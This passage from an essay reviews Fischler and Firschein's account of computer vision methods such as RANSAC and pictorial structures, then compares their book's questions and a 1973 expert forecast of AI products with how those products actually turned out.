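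The intermediate stage groups these arrays into regions, lines and surfaces. The wall and the road might each become one region, while the tree would probably break into hundreds of patches. To recover solid shapes, a program can label each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or the boundary of a surface that hides something behind it. If all surfaces are flat and no more than three meet at a point, only 18 combinations of labels can occur where lines meet. Since a line must have the same label at both ends, eliminating impossible combinations often leaves a single interpretation. This would work for the cottage if the program started with a perfect line drawing that left out the tree, but nobody had extended the method's guarantees to realistic scenes.

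A second photograph, taken from slightly to one side, makes it possible to calculate distances. Suppose the two lenses are 100 millimeters apart, each with a focal length of 50 millimeters, and the cottage door shifts by 1 millimeter between the images. The distance is the focal length times the separation, divided by the shift: 50 × 100 / 1 = 5,000 millimeters, or five meters. The difficult part is matching points in one image to their counterparts in the other.

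At the high level, the program compares the regions and surfaces with stored models, names the objects, and describes how they are related, for example as a network in which "beside" links "cottage" to "road." This takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. The task is also circular, because a branch is hard to identify without knowing that it belongs to a tree, and the tree is hard to identify without recognizing its branches. Designers avoided this problem by giving the program a short list of possible objects or telling it that the scene was outdoors.

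Even a correct description can be hard to use. Fischler and Firschein give the example of a robot that starts digging when told to get the box under the bush. They report that no program could describe scenes as well as a person could, and that the lower stages seldom supplied what the highest one needed. They concede that the low-level methods show few, if any, marks of reasoning. Only the later stages, which search through many possible interpretations and check the results, fit the claim in the preface.

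### Random samples and rubber sheets

Fischler had developed two of the methods in the chapter. One deals with misleading data. The edge of the road in the photograph should be a straight line, but some of the nearby edge points belong to the tree. The usual method of fitting a line uses all the points, so one bad point can pull the line far away from the true edge. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) proposed RANSAC, a method that can tolerate a large share of such errors. It picks two points at random, the minimum needed to define a line, and counts how many others lie close to that line. If too few do, it picks another pair. When half the points are bad, about one pair in four consists of two good points, so the chance of drawing 16 pairs without a good one is about 1 percent.

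RANSAC has lasted much better than most of the chapter. *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion* (2025) describes it as one of the most commonly used methods of its kind for several decades. The paper also addresses an error in nearly all programs that use RANSAC, caused by the 1981 approximation for the chance of drawing a good sample. "One time in four" is such an approximation. With only ten points, five of them good, the true chance of drawing a good pair is 5/10 × 4/9, or two in nine.

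The other method finds a known object whose shape may vary. Fischler and Firschein ask the reader to imagine a picture of the object on a transparent rubber sheet, which one lays over the photograph and stretches until the parts line up. A match costs more if the parts fit badly or the sheet has to stretch further. In their example, the object is a pattern of four numbers, to be found in a grid of sixteen:

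```
Pattern     Image
6 4         5 2 8 8
3 5         7 5 1 3
            8 1 5 7
            4 3 2 4
```

Links join the 6 to the 4, the 4 to the 5 below it, and the 5 to the 3 on its left. Each link can stretch by one place in its own direction, for a penalty of 1. Each number in the pattern also adds a penalty equal to the difference between it and the number it covers.

Suppose the pattern's 6 covers the 7 in the second row of the image. If the pattern is rigid, its top half covers 7 and 5, and its bottom half covers 8 and 1. The differences are 1, 1, 5 and 4, for a total of 11. If the link between the 4 and the 5 stretches, the bottom half moves down a row and covers 4 and 3 instead. Now the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the stretch adds 1, so the total falls to 6.

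The lowest cost of any match in this image is 6. Fischler and Firschein place the parts one at a time, keeping only the lowest-cost position for each, and find five matches with this cost. They miss a sixth, the block in the center with 5 and 1 above 1 and 5. In that block, the pattern's 4 falls on a 1, at a cost of 3. Stretching the link to reach the 3 beyond it costs only 2, so the procedure discards the central block before scoring its bottom half, which fits well. They note that a practical program could keep several positions for each part. The example is also too small to show why stretching is worthwhile, since two of the six best matches are rigid.

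Fischler and a colleague at Lockheed, the aerospace company, had published a version of this idea in 1973 that described an object as rigid pieces joined by springs. They observed that one could regard every human face as a distorted version of a single ideal face, but that it would be hopeless to specify all the possible distortions. The springs made this unnecessary. But they estimated that trying every permitted arrangement of a six-part object in an image of only 50 by 30 points would take about two days of computing, so they looked for shortcuts.

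These "pictorial structures" were little used for a long time, partly for this reason. *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2000) made the book's rubber sheet practical with an efficient way to find the best overall match, which it demonstrated on simple models of a person and a car.

### Doubts about signals-to-symbols

Fischler and Firschein end the chapter by criticizing the approach they have just explained. Under the heading "A Basic Concern About Signals-to-Symbols," they discuss a well-known photograph of a Dalmatian in which both the dog and the ground appear only as black patches on white. Most people eventually see the dog. Edge detection is nearly useless here, because most of the dog's outline is missing and the patches mean nothing by themselves. Guessing the picture's contents doesn't help much either, since the possibilities are endless.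 Even a program told to look for a Dalmatian would have no obvious way to find one. Seeing the dog seems to require the gestalt paradigm, and Fischler and Firschein did not know how signals-to-symbols could recognize the dog from such local measurements.

They also object to describing scenes in symbols. Ordinary language can't adequately describe the shape of a piece of driftwood, and a short list of named parts would do even worse. An image also shows directly which things are close together, whereas a symbolic description has to state every such relationship. Fischler and Firschein had made a related point in *The Brain and the Computer*, where they called a complete symbolic representation of an outdoor scene "an almost impossible task." They argued that a digital computer could model only what somebody understood and could describe formally. They still considered the signals-to-symbols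 approach "the only game in town" for the computers of their day.

Fischler and Firschein thought a general vision system would need a picturelike representation and a machine able to support it. The system would have to learn, because nobody could write down all the knowledge involved, and to experiment in the physical world whenever its models were not detailed enough.

Besides naming the objects in a scene, the system should be able to say what they are doing, what they are supposed to do, what they can do and what they intend. It should notice anything unusual, work out what has happened and why, and predict what will happen next. The book includes an old woodcut of a man about to fall into a well after a young woman has pushed him. A person understands this at a glance. The program in the chapter that comes closest to this ability, WHISPER, could predict from a simple drawing which block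 in a pile would topple.

### Networks that learn to see

Researchers eventually stopped designing most of the stages by hand. *Detecting People in Cubist Art* (2014) compares four ways of finding people in pictures, in chronological order. The first matches a single rigid template, which fails when a person's limbs move. The second, the deformable part model, descends from Fischler's springs. It learns the parts from examples, and they sometimes include ones no designer would choose, such as half a face. The third learns its parts from pictures on which people have marked body parts. The fourth, R-CNN, replaces hand-designed measurements of edges with features learned by a deep neural network.

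The change was only partial. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights over the image, as the Sobel operator does, but training sets the weights. Its first layer usually learns to detect edges. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) connects these networks to an earlier method and cites Fischler's work of 1973. However, each stage no longer has to produce something a person could name, such as a line or a surface.

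The turning point had come in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs, included the right label among its five guesses for about 85 percent of test images. The best rival did so for about 74 percent. Fischler and Firschein were right that vision systems would have to learn. They were also largely right about picturelike representations, since these networks arrange their features in grids that follow the layout of the image. But ordinary digital hardware turned out to support such representations well enough. The remark about outdoor scenes may still be true, but it matters less, because a network can recognize driftwood without anyone having described it.

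Physical experiment proved less necessary than Fischler and Firschein expected, though a robot still needs to push a box to find out whether it is heavy. Networks learned to recognize objects from photographs that other people had taken, without touching anything. Networks can now also reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. VGGT, released in 2025, estimates the camera positions and the shape of a scene within seconds from as few as one photograph or as many as hundreds. Earlier systems had to match points explicitly and then refine the result through a long calculation.

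Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, can now attempt every question on the book's list. Such a model could look at the woodcut and explain who pushed whom and what comes next. Yet in tests in 2024 and 2025, leading models often failed at much simpler tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross. When researchers added an extra leg to a picture of an animal, the models usually reported the normal number. Fischler and Firschein had observed that memories of past experience can influence what people see more than the image does, and this effect seems to be too strong in these models. Newer models may do better, but the errors show that explaining a scene and inspecting it closely are separate abilities. The book's list would not have revealed this weakness because most of its questions are about meaning.

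Whether vision is as hard as reasoning depends on how much one counts as vision. Programs became good at recognizing everyday objects about a decade before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so recognition alone was probably easier than the most difficult problem solving. This evidence is imperfect, because the internet offered far more labeled photographs to learn from than proofs of comparable difficulty. Programs learned to answer questions about purpose and intent later, and the models that do so learned from enormous amounts of text as well as images. Fischler and Firschein's comparison with reasoning is much more convincing for that part of vision.

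## The outlook of 1987 and the forecast of 1973

Fischler and Firschein close their opening chapter by asking what machines might ultimately be able to do, but give no dates. In 1973, they had helped ask a group of experts for such dates.

### Six questions without dates

In *Foundations*, the first part of the book, Fischler and Firschein list six questions under the heading "The Ultimate Limits of AI." Can people create a machine more intelligent than themselves? Does human intelligence have components that no animal has, or that no machine can duplicate? Can the AI of the day, which breaks problems into simple, precisely stated tasks, duplicate all intelligent behavior? Can a machine behave in a fully human way without having been human and grown up among people? Is intelligent behavior possible, or even conceivable, with existing kinds of computer? Does intelligent behavior depend on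 organic matter?

According to the preface to *Intelligence*, the epilogue discusses the related question of whether anyone can build an intelligent machine that functions in the world. It also restates the main arguments about treating intelligence as information processing that a machine can carry out.

It is hard to say what would count as a machine more intelligent than its makers, because the book lists eleven attributes of intelligence but gives no way of weighing them. A machine could be far ahead of people on some and behind on others. Fischler and Firschein report von Neumann's conjecture that automata below a certain level of complexity can only produce simpler offspring, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct something higher. If people are above that level, their own limits need not apply to what they build. But complexity is not the same as intelligence,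 and the coin-matching program shows that a very simple machine can beat people at one task.

The question about animals and machines combines two questions that can have different answers, since a pocket calculator can do long division and no animal can. Fischler and Firschein describe Gordon Gallup's test of self-awareness in animals, in which an animal must recognize itself in a mirror. Gallup found that chimpanzees and orangutans could learn to do this but gorillas could not, even though one gorilla, Koko, appeared to have some command of language. Fischler and Firschein conclude that the relationship between self-awareness, language and intelligence was still very poorly understood. The test has since become harder to interpret, because a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, has passed a version of it.

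Neural networks have made the question about simple tasks ambiguous. People built networks that recognize faces without dividing the task into subproblems, yet training such a network consists entirely of simple, precisely stated steps, such as multiplying numbers and adjusting weights. Fischler and Firschein seem to have meant steps that correspond to parts of the problem, and in that sense the answer is probably no.

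Language models complicate the question about human experience in a similar way. They have no human experience of their own, but they learned from an enormous amount of text written by people. They can pass for people in short conversations, which suggests that a machine doesn't need a childhood to do this, though it may still need to learn from people's experience.

Fischler and Firschein were much more definite about what computers could do in 1987 than about their ultimate limits. They considered the brain vastly superior in logical complexity, memory and the ability to learn. They thought a computer could compare with a person only in a very restricted field, such as a game with a limited number of positions and moves, where fast search and a perfect memory are a great advantage.

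The magazine Computers and People (1987) printed much of this chapter as an article, "Questions, Intelligence and Intelligent Behavior," starting in its March–April issue. In an editorial for the same issue, its editor, Edmund Berkeley, argued that programming a computer to be wise could become sensible and perhaps easy. He also expected the category of artificial intelligence to disappear gradually, because people stop calling a task artificial intelligence once it no longer perplexes them. Fischler and Firschein made no such prediction. They expected the old debate about mind and body to continue until someone proved that the mind has a physical basis.

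### Gathering blackberries

The chapter ends with a riddle that shows how far machines still had to go. A man of 20 can pick 10 pounds of blackberries in a day, and a woman of 18 can pick 9. How much will they bring back if they go to the woods together?

The arithmetic answer is 19 pounds. The joke is that a young couple alone in the woods may not spend the day picking blackberries. Fischler and Firschein ask the reader to consider how much information a machine would have to store to answer random questions of this kind, without explaining the joke or giving an answer. The ages are the clue, because they don't affect the sum and a reader may wonder why they are there. To get from the clue to the joke, a reader has to know something about young people and the privacy of woods, and that people sometimes disguise jokes as arithmetic.

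Language models have been able to explain jokes since at least 2022, when Google showed that its PaLM model could explain jokes that were new to it. This was easier than the blackberry question in one respect, because the researchers told the model that the texts were jokes.

Another fruit-picking problem tests nearly the opposite skill, ignoring a detail that seems relevant but isn't. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some leading models subtracted the five. A model that always looks for a hidden meaning would do well on the blackberry problem, where a seemingly irrelevant detail matters, but badly on this one.

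SimpleBench is a broader test, made up of trick questions about everyday situations. People averaged about 84 percent on it. The best model scored about 42 percent in the autumn of 2024 and about 76 percent a year later, and much stronger models have come out since. The blackberry question would no longer be a good test, because the book went online in 2007 and a model may have learned from a copy. The answer of 19 pounds is also not clearly wrong, since the couple may be hard workers.

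### Asking 41 experts

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, took a more practical approach to the future. They listed products that AI research might lead to and asked experts when each would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its likely uses and effects were desirable. Fischler and Firschein worked at Lockheed at the time. Their co-authors, L. Stephen Coles and Jay M. Tenenbaum, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which later became SRI International.

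The four described the project for engineers in "Intelligent machines are on the way" (IEEE Spectrum, 1974). They had started with 21 products, which they presented to a workshop of engineers in San Francisco. The participants were asked to imagine advising a company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, that had hired some of the best people in the field and had to choose what to make. They judged 13 of the products feasible and likely to be available within 15 years.

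Forty-one AI experts took part in a Delphi study, a forecast in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They answered anonymously, so they could express an unusual opinion without embarrassment. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in all.

Fischler and his colleagues were frank about the method's weaknesses. Some experts disagreed with the questionnaire but didn't think it worth the effort to correct, so they answered half-heartedly. The experts also had to rate their own expertise. Modest specialists rated themselves too low and novices rated themselves too high, so most ended up as "moderately expert" and the real specialists counted for less than they should have. The team tried to correct for this with a technique from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization, but doubted that any valid solution existed.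 People also tend to move toward a group's answer whether or not it is right, so agreement in the last round is only weak evidence.

The article illustrates nine of the products and gives the date by which the experts expected a prototype of each.

| Product | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Could tell apart 50 to 100 voices, prints or faces | Late 1970s |
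| Order taker that understands speech | Catalog of about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Separate programs for particular tests and diseases | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot with vision | Laboratory system that mounted wheels on a hub | About 1980 |
| Universal game player | A separate program for each game | 1980 |
| Automated intelligence system, which draws inferences from incoming data | People had to select and encode the data | Early 1980s |
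| Robot tutor | Programs that accepted some unexpected questions | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Pacemakers that respond to the heart | Mid-1980s |

The experts expected prototypes of all nine products within about a dozen years. The article gives only one approximate date for each, so a reader can't tell whether the experts nearly agreed or differed by decades.

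### How the products turned out

The forecast for the industrial robot was the most accurate. Around 1980, General Motors robots at a Canadian foundry used cameras to find castings on a moving conveyor belt and then picked them up. This was a prototype with eye-hand coordination, as the experts had predicted, but it was still far from the product described in the article, which would inspect and assemble goods in many kinds of factories.

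Automatic identification came a few years late for fingerprints and decades late for faces. In 1984 the San Francisco police began searching their fingerprint files by computer, although a human examiner still had to confirm each match. For faces, the best date is probably 2014, when a Facebook system came close to human accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person.

The talking typewriter was to transcribe normal speech at normal speed, with no more errors than a human typist. By 1987 IBM's Tangora machine could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but the speaker had to pause after each word. That year Susan Scown of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation wrote in Computers and People that speech understanding needed much more research before it would be in wide commercial use. In 1997 Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program for ordinary personal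 computers, could take continuous dictation after its user had spent some time training it. In 2016 a Microsoft system transcribed recorded telephone calls about as accurately as professional transcribers did. The forecast was therefore about 30 years too early, or about 12 if one ignores the error rate.

The forecast of an automatic diagnostician is harder to score. Computers could already interpret electrocardiograms in 1974, so the experts must have meant a more general system that would take data directly from patients. In 2018 US regulators approved a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor's interpretation, but it diagnoses only that disease. In 2025 Microsoft tested a much more general system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. It diagnosed about 85 percent of them correctly, compared with 20 percent for a group of experienced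 doctors. The test put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not consult books or colleagues, and the system read written case records instead of examining patients. Whether the 2018 or the 2025 system is counted, the forecast was off by about four decades.

The experts expected a robot tutor near the level of a human teacher by the early 1980s. The best evidence that such a tutor now exists is a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 194 physics students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor at home than from a well-taught class on the same material. However, the trial covered only two lessons, and the instructors had given the tutor worked solutions. It also compared the tutor with a class rather than with one-on-one human tutoring, which would have been closer to what the experts forecast.

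The universal game player was to play anything from chess to Monopoly, at any level from novice to master. People were to be able to teach it a new game as they would teach a human opponent, which made it much harder to build. Chess programs improved quickly, and Berkeley reported in his 1987 editorial that they already played better than 95 percent of chess club members. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could play only chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method, but it had to train separately for each game, and programmers had to code the rules.

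The closest match so far may be a system that Google DeepMind described in 2025, about 45 years after the forecast date. A language model reads a game's rules in ordinary English and some examples of play, then writes a program that simulates the game. A search procedure uses the program to choose moves. The system did at least as well as a leading language model choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, several of which the researchers had invented for the test. This result does not show that the system plays at a master's level.

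The experts were roughly right about narrow demonstrations but wrong by decades about the products as the article describes them. Many may have had only a narrow demonstration in mind, since "prototype" can mean almost anything from a laboratory trick to a nearly finished machine. Fischler and his colleagues had warned in the article that people tend to overestimate what will happen soon and underestimate what will happen later.

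### The same obstacles in both works

The dates in the 1973 article came from the 41 experts, and the article ends with a long list of unsolved problems that reads like a plan for the book. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that Fischler and Firschein were optimists in 1973 and had become cautious by 1987.

Representation comes first on the list. A programmer could give a computer a good representation of a problem, but nobody knew how to make the computer find one itself. The article then turns to perception. People often interpret the parts of an object in light of the whole, as Gestalt psychologists had observed, while machines had to work from the parts to the whole. Each part could easily have too many possible interpretations for a machine to handle. Both problems became main themes of the book.

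Language was another obstacle. In the article's example, a car has run over a toy in a driveway. The speaker blames the listener for "it," complains that "it" was in the wrong place, and adds that "it" now has a nick and needed repaving. The first "it" is the accident, the second is probably the toy, and the third must be the driveway, because only the driveway could be repaved. Grammar doesn't show what each "it" refers to, so one has to know about toys and driveways, just as one has to know about young couples to see the point of the blackberry question.

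In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues set out the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests computers on this kind of problem. By 2019, language models answered about 90 percent of its questions correctly. They had learned from large amounts of text, without anyone programming in facts about driveways.

The article's last group of obstacles concerns reasoning. Theorem-proving programs took longer the more facts they had, because they could not ignore the irrelevant ones. They also could not cope with useful contradictions, whereas a person who knows that a whale is a mammal may still find it convenient to treat it as a fish for some purposes.

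This list is hard to reconcile with the predicted dates. Fischler and his colleagues wrote that a computer could not divide speech into words without knowing the structure of the language and often the meaning of what someone was saying. They also wrote that nobody could yet program a computer to handle sophisticated language. A talking typewriter for normal speech needed at least a partial solution to this problem, yet the experts expected a prototype within about a dozen years. One critic the team consulted compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon. For the talking typewriter, at least, the comparison was too harsh, since recognizing a few words was a real step toward recognizing many. But it was a fair warning against using past progress to estimate how much work remained.

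Fischler and Firschein don't mention the 1973 forecast in the book's preface or opening chapter. They may have lost confidence in predicting dates by then, or they may have left the forecast out because a book about the nature of intelligence has little need for a schedule of products.

### Work, safety and company

The two works differ most in their attention to social effects. The book has no chapter on them, although its opening chapter discusses the misuse of IQ tests. The 1974 article warns about almost every product. The talking typewriter might displace secretaries, and the industrial robot might displace production workers. Governments might use automatic identification to monitor individuals. Artificial organs would raise the question of when a person with many mechanical parts is dead or has become a machine.

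Some of the more general worries have aged well. Fischler and his colleagues expected machines to provide conversation, companionship and even "physical gratification," and thought people might then have less contact with each other. They did not claim to know if this would be harmful, but thought psychologists should take an interest. Companies now sell chatbots as companions, and psychologists are studying the effects. Fischler and his colleagues also thought that a few people might end up making more of the decisions, and that society might come to depend completely on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting.

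The article is more concrete about safety. Some laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure people, and the team considered any mobile, fast, strong and unpredictable machine extremely hazardous, especially around children. They asked whether designers should be free to release such machines into streets and homes without review, and who should decide whether the judgments built into a machine were antisocial. They proposed a review board like those in medicine, made up of AI researchers with legal, political and other advisers. The board would recommend laws, set standards and suggest guidelines, but the proposal gave it no power to stop a product.

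*Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) responded to the study that October in the bulletin of a society for AI researchers. It welcomed the "timely burst of attention" to the subject. The conference where the team presented its forecast had also held three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI. Most of the works that the response cites are about computers and society or about politics, including a memo by Rob Kling on how urban data systems shift power. Kling's subject points to a gap in the Delphi study. It was reasonable to ask AI experts when a talking typewriter would work, but secretaries were at least as qualified to judge whether it was desirable.
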